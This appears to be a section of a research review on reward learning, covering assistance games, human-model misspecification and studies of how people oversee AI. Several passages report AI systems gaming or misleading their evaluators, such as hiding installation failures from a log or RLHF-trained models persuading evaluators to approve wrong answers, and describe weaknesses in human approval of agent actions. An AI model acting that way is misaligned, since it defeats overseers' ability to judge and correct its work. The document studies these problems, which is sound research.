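An assistant in these games maximises what the person actually gets. Most chatbots learn differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of results, a program infers a reward function from their choices, and the AI trains to score well on it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that if the evaluators see only part of what the AI did, this training favours whatever looks best to them, given their beliefs about the part they can't see.

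An AI judged by people who see only part of the facts can go wrong in two ways. In what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the AI looks better because it leads evaluators to overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's. In overjustification, it leads them to underestimate its work less than they would underestimate the best policy's, but the work is actually less valuable. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these, provided the truly best policy doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

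In their example, an AI installs a driver, worth 1, and can then try to install a second program. Success is worth another 10 and failure costs 5. The AI can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose that a hidden failure costs 10 instead of 5. The evaluator sees only a log. She values an open failure at 1 − 5 = −4. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping after the driver. If she assigns probability q to a hidden failure when she sees that log, she values it at 1 − 10q. Hiding a failure therefore looks better to her than an open failure if q is below one half.

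More suspicion doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that q is 0.6 and the second installation works only 20% of the time. The AI should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values stopping at −5 because she suspects a hidden failure. Attempting the second installation openly is worth −1 on average, and she values it at −1. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it is worth 2 less than stopping.

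The problem arises because the evaluator doesn't know what the AI did. Random noise in her comparisons doesn't cause it, since the analysis allows unlimited comparisons and the noise averages out. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear in a case they call unrealistic, where she is an ideal reasoner who knows the AI's exact policy and can work out its true average value without seeing anything. Later experiments found that trained language models do mislead evaluators.

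The AI's objective matters as much as the evaluator's limited view. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that can switch on error logging before an installation that works half the time. The person can then run an experiment worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, she won't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the log shows the installation worked and gets 0.5 on average, so an assistant that maximises her real reward turns logging on.

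Lang and colleagues also tried a partial remedy, in which the training program takes account of what the evaluator sees and believes. In three of four simulated cases, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the evaluator whether or not the AI had suppressed error messages, so her feedback couldn't show how she would value the two outcomes separately. Where feedback is enough to determine such values, Lang and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the corresponding error when the learning program, rather than the evaluator, sees only part of the facts.

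### Which cause applies to a given overseer

Missing information and irrationality call for different remedies, and only some of these failures need both.

| What the AI does | Does it require missing information? | Does it require irrationality? | What removes the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs legacy code without asking | Yes | No | Telling her which code it is |
| Prefers that she know less about her situation | Yes | Yes, she ignores what its question implies | Her taking the question into account |
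| Removes incompatible versions from a list | Yes | No | Telling her which versions work |
| Stages a false choice | Yes, it doesn't know her preferences | Yes, she is short-sighted | Her stating her preferences |
| Withholds the size of a gap | No | Yes | A change in how she errs |
| Hides failures during training | Yes | No | Letting evaluators see the failures |

Which results apply to a particular overseer depends first on whether the AI can tell her what it knows in a form she can use in the time available. Someone who approves one surgical plan a week may be able to absorb it all, but someone who checks hundreds of software changes a day can't, so the results on limited communication apply to her.

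Researchers could measure her pattern of errors by giving her decisions with known answers, sometimes with only a recommendation and sometimes with all the details, and comparing how much value she loses each way. Counting mistakes would not be enough, because many of them may lose little value. The test should also vary how often the AI asks, to see whether she takes its reasons for asking into account.

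Without such a test, the assistant has to guess, and one wrong guess can do more harm than the other. In the example with gaps of 10 and 1, suppose the assistant withholds the gap because it believes β is 1. If β is really 5, she loses an extra 0.55 per decision. Always telling her the gap never adds more than about 0.11 to her loss, whatever her noise level.

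## How much a small error in the model of the human costs

The four views also differ on whether an assistant with a nearly correct model of the human learns nearly the right reward function. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a roughly correct model was often good enough, but the simulations covered only a handful of biases, so they can't show how bad the result could get. Two groups have tried to settle the question with theorems. One expects reward learning to improve steadily as models of the human improve, while the other finds that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

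### A bound on the error

The optimistic result comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their assistant watches a person act and picks the reward parameters θ̃ under which its human model makes her actions most probable. If her true parameters are θ\*, the error in the reward is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖². The error in the human model is a divergence D, which is the average of

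log(true probability of her action / probability the model gives it)

over the situations she meets and the actions she takes, with the model set to her true parameters. D is zero if the model predicts her perfectly.

When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, a person could behave almost exactly as the human model predicts and still mislead the assistant about their reward parameters. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, there could be such a person for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, but whose reward parameters the assistant infers with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

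In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She likes low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. But if θ is below 0.001, she also very strongly likes numbers in a tiny interval around 1. An assistant that sees her pick 1 will conclude that θ is close to 1, when it is really close to 0. The interval is so narrow that she would rarely pick from it, so a record of her picking 1 is very unrepresentative of her behaviour. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because someone would have to design her quirk around the recorded data.

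Their main theorem averages over the data that the person would produce:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D

The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, to curve downwards everywhere by at least c. As θ increases, an action may therefore become more likely and then less likely, but not the reverse. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not turn her towards vanilla.

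With unlimited data, the bound follows in a few lines. Let L(θ) be the average of −log of the probability that the assistant's model gives to her actions. The assistant picks the θ̃ that makes L smallest, and the bend in the curves ensures that

L(θ\*) − L(θ̃) ≥ (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²

Even a perfect predictor could not bring L below L(θ\*) − D, so the left side is at most D, which gives the theorem. This argument needs the condition only for the assistant's own model, and only on average over the situations the person meets. Designers could therefore check it without studying anyone. (Hong and colleagues also impose the condition on the person's real behaviour, and their printed proof treats as a divergence an average that isn't one.)

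Suppose an assistant is estimating how much more someone likes tea than coffee. The true gap is 1, and the assistant considers gaps between −2 and 2. It assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1, which predicts that a person with a gap of 1 chooses tea 73% of the time, but this person chooses it 70% of the time. Then D is about 0.0024 and c is about 0.105, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.21. The assistant's estimate is 0.85, an error of 0.15.

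The condition can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up from the centre is worth the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move only if θ is below 4 or above 6. Similarly, someone might walk up the same street for very mild food or very spicy food, and an assistant that saw her set off could not tell which she wanted.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for two specific biases. If the person's discount factor is γ\* and the assistant assumes γ̃, then

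D ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

A similar formula covers false beliefs about how the world works. These bounds can be very loose. The paper's gridworlds have five actions, a reward of 3 for reaching the goal, and a correct discount factor of 0.98. For someone who uses 0.97, the formula gives a bound of 500. The squared error in those worlds can't exceed 9, so the theorem rules nothing out unless c is above 111.

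### Tests in simulation and with ten people

The experiments are more encouraging than the formulas, because in every case a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward. In the gridworlds, the assistant had to infer how much a person valued a distant goal compared with a nearer reward worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too steeply. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, the assistant had to infer the pad's position from the way the player flew. The simulated players misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning the game.

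Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all ten and treated its play as the true human behaviour. They gave the assistant a series of human models that mixed near-optimal play with this imitation. The more weight a model put on the imitation, the more accurately the assistant located the pad.

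This is evidence that real mistakes need not be adversarial. But the series of models led straight to the correct one, and research on human behaviour may not improve models so directly. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, which matters a great deal.

### What each human model tolerates

The pessimistic results begin with *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023). It defines a human model as robust to a kind of person if an assistant that uses the model is guaranteed to learn a reward function equivalent to that person's true one. "Equivalent" can mean that the two functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

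Three diners show the difference between these standards. Each values three dishes at 3, 2 and 1. The first follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, and the second follows it but makes more random errors than the assistant assumes. The assistant ranks the dishes correctly for both. The third diner orders the dishes 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, because the worst one is at the top of the menu. The assistant identifies her favourite but reverses the other two, so it will order her the worst dish if her favourite sells out.

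Skalse and Abate prove that this pattern is general. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann noise correctly identifies the best policies if, in every situation, the person takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action at least occasionally. It learns the correct ranking of all policies only if the noise level is the only thing it gets wrong about the person.

They also study two other models. One assumes that the person is perfectly rational and tolerates no error, because it treats any change in her choices as a change in what is best for her. The other, maximum causal entropy, assumes that she maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The table combines these results with those of a second paper. "No guarantee" means that the inference can go badly wrong, not that it always will.

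| What the assistant gets wrong | Assumes perfect rationality | Assumes Boltzmann noise | Assumes maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level | Does not apply | Full ranking is right | Full ranking is right |
| Frequencies of all but the best actions | No guarantee | Best policies are right | No simple rule |
| Discount factor, by any amount | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Beliefs about how the world works, by any amount | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
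| Behaviour in general, by a small amount | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In the off-switch game, assuming the wrong noise level β is also harmless if the assistant learned everything it knows about the person from her choices. The error rescales all the values the assistant has estimated, including Δ, its incentive to wait, but the sign of Δ stays the same, so the assistant makes the same decision. The error matters only if asking reduces the payoff by a fixed amount or the assistant has other information about how large the payoffs are.

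Skalse and Abate showed that a nearly correct discount factor isn't guaranteed to produce even a similar ranking of policies, though they had presumed it would in their previous paper, from 2023.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Judging whether a learned reward function is nearly right requires a measure of the distance between two reward functions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject the plain distance that Hong and colleagues use, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing any decision. The distance can also be tiny between the reward functions of two people who always choose different drinks, if one values tea at 0.01 and coffee at 0 and the other has those values reversed.

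An alternative, called a STARC metric, compares two reward functions by removing the parts of each that never affect a decision, scaling what is left to a standard size, and taking half the distance between the results. Two functions that rank all policies alike have a distance of 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders have a distance of 1. Almost all pairs have a distance close to 0.5, meaning they are more or less unrelated. A small STARC distance guarantees that an assistant using the wrong function loses only a small fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance means it could lose a large fraction.

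A human model is ε-robust to a kind of person if the reward function learned with it is always within ε of the true one. Three further conditions exclude special cases, such as behaviour that the model considers impossible. The Boltzmann model is ε-robust to a person exactly when she acts like a Boltzmann person with a reward function within ε of her own. This condition is complete, but Skalse and Abate admit that it is hard to interpret, so they examine some common errors separately.

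One is any small change in behaviour. They prove that no human model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward function is robust to such changes, for any ε below 1. Suppose someone values tea at 100.01 and coffee at 100. At β = 1, she chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If a slight bias lowers this to 49.75%, the assistant concludes that she prefers coffee. Requiring reward functions to be large doesn't help, because the 100 that both drinks share has no effect on her choice.

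### A wrong discount factor

Errors about discounting can do more damage. Suppose a person halves the value of a reward for every step she has to wait. She takes 1 now over 3 in two steps, because the later reward is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to her now. An assistant that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers from her choice that the later reward is worth less than 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23. If it then chooses for her between that reward and one worth 1.5, both available immediately, it will pick the 1.5, and she will get half of what she could have had.

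In this case, a better discount factor does produce a better estimate. If the person chooses with Boltzmann noise at β = 1, she takes the reward of 1 about 56% of the time. After enough choices, an assistant that assumes 0.9 will estimate the later reward at 0.75/0.81, or about 0.93. One that assumes 0.51 will estimate it at 0.75/0.26, or about 2.88, which is close to the true value of 3.

However, that assistant knew everything except the size of one reward. Skalse and Abate describe a journey of two stages, each with its own unknown reward. Suppose a reward function fits the person's choices, and a second one adds 510 to the reward for the first stage and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for the second, which comes one step later. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.51 values the journey the same under both, because 510 − 0.51 × 1,000 = 0. But the person's discount factor is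 0.5, so the journey is worth 510 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 more to her under the second. The assistant cannot tell the two reward functions apart, although they would lead her to different choices. With larger numbers, the difference can be arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions have consequences, a small error in the model of the human can leave the learned reward function at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one. The learned function may then be no better than an unrelated one.

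### Wrong beliefs about the world

The same problem arises if the assistant is wrong about what the person expects to happen. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, someone walks on a floor that she believes is slippery, so she expects a step to the right to take her straight right or along either diagonal, with equal probability. She may get a reward of 1 from each move, or 2 from each diagonal and −1 from going straight. Both average 1, so she behaves the same way in either case. An assistant that thinks she expects to go straight will conclude that she likes going straight, but in the second case she dislikes it.

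In a longer paper from late 2024, Skalse and Abate show that a correct human model doesn't remove this difficulty if the assistant learns in one environment and acts in another. Even if it knows exactly what the person believed about the slippery floor, it can't tell which of the two reward functions she has, and they lead to opposite choices on a dry floor. They prove that a reward function learned in one environment can be at the maximum distance from the true one in another, even if the environments differ only slightly. The same holds if the discount factor changes.

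### Why the two groups disagree

The theorems are compatible. In the two-stage journey, the assistant's predictions are the same for every reward function on the line between the two. The log-probability is therefore flat along that line, so c is zero and the bound 2D/c is infinite. Hong and colleagues rule this out by assuming strong log-concavity. They also assume that the data single out one reward function, because they treat identifiability as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that the data fail to single out one reward function in most real cases, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition which Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that relying on the bound where its conditions fail could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

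The groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues treat reversing a preference of 0.01 as a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate treat it as the largest possible, because they measure losses as a fraction of what is at stake. Neither measure is wrong in general. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.01, confusing tea with coffee does the person almost no harm. But someone with β = 100 and a gap of 1 would make the same choices, so an assistant that doesn't know the noise level can't tell whether its mistake is trivial.

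Hong and colleagues average over the data that one person is likely to produce, while Skalse and Abate look for the worst case among all possible reward functions, so a single bad pair of functions is enough for them to judge a human model not robust. They point out that designers could consider only likely reward functions. If the true function belongs to some restricted set with 99% probability, the assistant always picks from that set when it can, and the human model is robust within it, then the guarantee holds with at least 99% probability. Designers would then need to choose a set that is small enough to exclude the bad pairs but still contains what the person wants.

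Ordinary investments also involve costs and benefits that almost cancel, much like the rewards of 510 and −1,000, even though those figures look contrived. Suppose someone would only just accept 100 units of effort now for a benefit in 20 years. If her yearly discount factor is 0.94, the benefit must be worth about 345 to her. An assistant that assumes 0.95 will estimate it at about 279, a fifth too low. This error is serious but not catastrophic, and it comes from a discount factor that is off by only 0.01.

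The optimistic conclusion is therefore more plausible for narrow tasks, where designers know almost everything about the reward and the assistant has to fill in only a few numbers. The pessimistic conclusion applies to a general assistant with a very flexible reward function, such as a large neural network, unless something else rules out the functions that fit equally well. A guarantee for such an assistant that depends on a correct human model could fail if that model is slightly wrong.

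### Watching people in more than one environment

Observing the person in different circumstances is one way to rule out those functions. On a dry floor, the two walkers from the earlier example would go in opposite directions. Earlier researchers showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify a reward function. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the assistant choose the environment for each new demonstration. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks the one that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

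The worst-case loss from using the learned reward, across the available environments, provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a simulation with 100 mazes, a version that skipped the initial cycle did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that she was indifferent between all the squares she could reach.

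The basic theorem assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally apart from noise of a known level. Villin and colleagues extend it to other demonstrators, with an additional error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. A slightly mistaken demonstrator therefore causes only a small additional error, much as Hong and colleagues would predict. The result also covers use in other environments.

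The conditions are still restrictive. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features with weights of limited size, and the experiments used only simulated demonstrators. In environments outside the available set, some error can remain however many demonstrations are given. This error depends on the demonstrator's mistakes, so more demonstrations from someone who always makes the same serious mistake may not reduce it. An assistant in someone's home also can't set up the environments it learns from, and would have to rely on the variety of everyday life.

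### Options the person never considered

An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she doesn't notice a cheaper, larger packet in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

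The robot was wrong about only one item in the shop, but this error has a large effect on its predictions. Suppose the shopper values the dull packet at 3 and the flashy one at 1, and the robot thinks the reverse is equally likely. With β = 1, it expects a shopper with her true values to buy the flashy packet 12% of the time, but she buys it every time. After one purchase, the robot is 88% sure that she prefers the flashy packet, and after three it is 99.8% sure. The divergence D is about 2.1, nearly 900 times as large as in the tea example. A bound like that of Hong and colleagues can't offer much protection here, because even a seemingly minor mistake makes the bound large if it causes the model to predict behaviour badly.

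Freedman and colleagues simulated several kinds of mismatch in grids containing lava. They measured loss as how much less reward the robot earned than it would have if it had known the person's real options, so a negative loss means the mistake helped.

| Which options the robot thinks the person had | Could she choose the best one? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of her real options | Yes | 0.04 |
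| All her real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of her real options and some extra ones | Yes | −0.001 |
| All her real options and some extra ones | No | 0.228 |
| Some of her real options and some extra ones | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mismatches did no harm. The figures in the first two rows are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Gains and losses cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other.

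The last row is much worse, with a maximum loss of 24.7. In this case, the person may have only bad routes available and take the least bad one. If the robot's list of her options leaves out the even worse routes and adds better ones that she couldn't have taken, her choice looks like the worst on the list. The robot then concludes that she wants a long walk through as much lava as possible, when she wants the opposite.

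Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, because the robot is then less likely to leave out the worse ones. This makes the extreme case rarer, but it would not have helped the shopper, since the robot's mistake was to include a packet she hadn't seen. Freedman and colleagues drew most of the option sets at random, so the averages don't show how often each mismatch occurs among real people. In one test with a more realistic bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the loss was 0.666.

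### What researchers could measure

Designers can look for flat curves in the assistant's model of the human without any human data, by searching for two reward functions that predict the same behaviour but recommend different actions. If the search finds such a pair, the assistant needs stronger assumptions about the reward or observations from another environment. If it finds none, the next step is to measure D, which requires human data. Researchers could give people tasks with known payoffs, such as money, and compare how often they choose each option with what the model predicts.

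The same tasks would show whether people choose the best option more often than any other. The Boltzmann model requires this in every situation, so an average would not be enough. A person who chooses well in 95 of 100 situations could still mislead the assistant in the other five.

To measure how steeply people discount future rewards, researchers could offer each person rewards of different sizes after different delays. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates vary fairly widely. An assistant could run its inference with the highest and lowest plausible discount factors and see whether it would act differently. If not, the exact factor probably doesn't matter for that task. Researchers could test beliefs by asking people to predict what will happen before they act, for example where a lander will come down. To find out which options someone considered, they could track eye movements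 or ask, for example, which packets a shopper noticed.

The most direct test would be to learn a reward function from people's choices in one environment and use it to predict their choices in another with the same payoffs. If the human model fitted the original choices well but the predictions fail, then either several reward functions fitted those choices or people's errors changed with the setting. Repeating the test with the true payoffs instead of the learned ones would separate these explanations, because any remaining failure must come from the model of the errors.

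## What experiments with real people show, and what they leave open

Most of the humans in the experiments so far were simulated by computer programs. The few real people, such as the ten Lunar Lander players, did simple tasks. The four views differ on whether real people meet the theorems' conditions. Recent studies have observed larger numbers of people working alongside an AI, rating its answers and approving its actions, but hardly any of these studies were designed to test a theorem.

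### Building a house with an assistant

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) designed an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to infer it from what she builds. Whenever either of them places or removes a block, both gain a point if the change is right and lose one if it is wrong. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

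Laidlaw and colleagues had to train the assistant with a simulated person, so they compared eight models of human behavior. Two planned to earn as many points as possible, one of them with roughly Boltzmann noise. Three imitated recordings of 18 sessions played by five people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares one model of each kind with real people.

| | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | Typical probability the model gave to a person's real move |
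|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 42% | 80% | |
| Planning with Boltzmann-like noise | 96% | 99% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Imitation | 17% | 41% | 15% |
| Imitation and planning | 44% | 75% | 14% |

The Boltzmann-like model was therefore badly wrong about these people. Its divergence D, Hong and colleagues' measure of model error, was at least 10, compared with 2.1 for the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. Some of the gap probably reflects slow key presses rather than poor judgement, but either would mislead an assistant that treats every move as meaningful.

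Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant in repeated games with the model in the last row. A neural network learned to use the game so far to predict the assistant's best move, the points still to come, the block that belongs in each position, and the person's next move. Before acting, the assistant used these predictions to try out sequences of moves, much as a chess program does. An assistant trained with a standard method, which did not separate prediction from choosing moves, had barely helped. Its early guesses usually lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing.

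Sixteen participants then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a human expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the new assistant broke similar ones.

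This is good evidence for the view of Russell and his colleagues that an approximate human model can be enough, since the model came from only five other people. The assistants trained with the two point-maximising models did worst, which suggests that a realistic model matters. However, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistants using simulated people, and tested only one of the eight with real people.

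The experiment provides much less evidence about safety. The assistant could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, and the person had no switch to turn it off. A wrong block in Minecraft is easy to remove, whereas deleting a backup can't be undone. The blueprint also gave each participant a single fixed goal, so nobody could be tempted or undecided, or change their mind. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suited them and the experiment did not test Yudkowsky's objection about a wrong prior.

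### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects the people who check an AI's answers, by having them judge the work of models before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

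| Task | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward learned from general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved their work more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The off-switch theorem treats the error rate as a property of the person, whereas here it rose by 7 to 16 percentage points because of how the AI had learned.

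Ordinary training probably wouldn't do this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The program that scored the answers wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they repeated the second row's training with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or correct the training for the other two rows.

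The evaluators did approve those wrong answers, so the figures still show how easily a persuasive AI can mislead people in a hurry. But the claim that standard training produces such an AI by itself has lost support. With the passage missing, the experiment is closer to a demonstration of Lang and colleagues' theorem about evaluators who see only part of the facts. Some later evidence points in the same direction. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to over 80%, and in a simulated marketplace it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

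### Bias and disagreement in the feedback itself

People can also fail to notice when their own choices are misrepresented to them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

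The original choices may have been sound, so the 91% figure is not an error rate. But the finding does weaken the natural safeguard of asking people to confirm their preferences, because an assistant that has misread someone could ask "you preferred this one, didn't you?" and get a sincere yes.

Wu also flipped labels in a training set to measure the harm from wrong feedback. Flipping between a sixth and a third of them halved the score gap between better and worse answers, while the usual accuracy measure barely changed. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls did far more harm than flipping those on the clearest 30%. A Boltzmann-rational person also errs mostly on close calls but gets some of them right, whereas Wu flipped every one, which made the error systematic instead of random.

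One possible remedy is to trust some feedback less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, replace the single noise level with one for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. On the scale used here, the noise level for that comparison is then

β = 1 + exp(k(D − θ))

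where θ is the point at which suspicion starts to count and k sets how sharply. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a noise level of 1.02 and one with D = 0.9 gets about 56, so the second has almost no influence.

In the main test, three labels in four favoured the biased answer, so the right answer can prevail only if each of its labels has more than three times the weight of a biased one. These noise levels easily give it that much weight. The resulting model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, up from 42.4% before any training. When Horter and colleagues used a fixed noise level, the model answered fewer than 2% correctly, whichever level they chose. The earlier result of Milli and colleagues would suggest this outcome.

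Horter and colleagues constructed the labels from questions that psychologists and others had designed to expose known biases, each with an agreed right answer, rather than collecting biased labels from people. The method also depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it could hardly recognise. The system used twenty labelled examples of each bias to detect when the judge's verdicts were reversed, and Armstrong and Mindermann would call those labels normative assumptions.

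Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used real disagreements, including 10,461 comparisons by 227 people. They assume each comparison has a hidden true answer. Their program estimates those answers, scores each person by how often she matches the estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats. In a simplified case with two possible answers, one person is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. If the first person picks A and the others both pick B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1, so her answer outweighs theirs.

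The method improved most of the benchmark scores, usually by a few points. In one test, the share of wins against a reference model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The apparent errors in this data came from real people, but they may not have been errors. Two people who disagree about which answer is more helpful may simply want different things, and the method can't distinguish this from a mistake. It also measures a rater's reliability by agreement with other raters. If most raters are swayed by length and one reads closely, it will score the close reader as less reliable.

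### How people perform as overseers

The off-switch game is about approving actions, and two studies from August 2026 directly measured how people do this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of these seven and rarely blocked the actions the task required.

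Another group first wrote standing rules, such as never letting the agent delete anything, but still let through about 60% of the extra actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then mostly said yes. Some may have wanted the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the larger study, which Anthropic ran on its coding agent. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

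Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with that check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers might also have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which is consistent with approval by habit. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, however. They may think harder about plans, or they may just want changes more often.

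Most of the professional testers missed a clear case, so they were far from vigilant in Nayebi's sense. The off-switch condition also depends on how often people block good actions. Anthropic gives no figure for this, but since users reject only 3% of all requests, 3% is a reasonable upper estimate. If good and bad actions have equal stakes, asking beats acting when

0.136 × P(bad) > 0.03 × P(good)

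This requires the action to have at least an 18% chance of being bad.

| When the request comes | Dangerous commands blocked | Ask if P(bad) exceeds, equal stakes | Ask if P(bad) exceeds, harm 100 times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session | 17% | 15% | 0.18% |
| Average | 13.6% | 18% | 0.22% |
| After 50 or more requests | 5% | 38% | 0.60% |

An assistant that shared the user's goals would therefore carry out most routine commands without asking, but would still ask about rare commands that could be disastrous. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The table also shows why a single error rate, like the e of the earlier examples, can mislead. If one command in 100 is dangerous, someone who approves everything is wrong only 1% of the time but stops none of the dangerous commands.

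The theorem also assumes that asking has no downside. If the fall from 17% to 5% is due to fatigue, an assistant that always waits for the person's answer will tire them, and each unnecessary question will make their next answer less reliable.

Records of real accidents add little to this evidence. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that someone stopped the system in 31.7% of recorded incidents with highly autonomous AI and in 17.6% of those with the least autonomous AI. But incident records omit most cases in which a person stepped in before anything went wrong, so neither figure shows how often overseers succeed.

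### Why the combined effect is unknown

It is hard to tell from these findings whether a typical person meets the theorems' conditions, partly because researchers usually study one weakness at a time. A real overseer may be hurried, easily persuaded and short-sighted at once, and nobody has measured how often these weaknesses occur together. Researchers could measure this by giving several hundred people the same set of tasks with known answers, including dangerous commands, misleading arguments and choices between delayed payments. Careful selection of overseers would help a great deal if the same people fail at everything, whereas a second reviewer would often catch what the first one missed if the failures are spread evenly.

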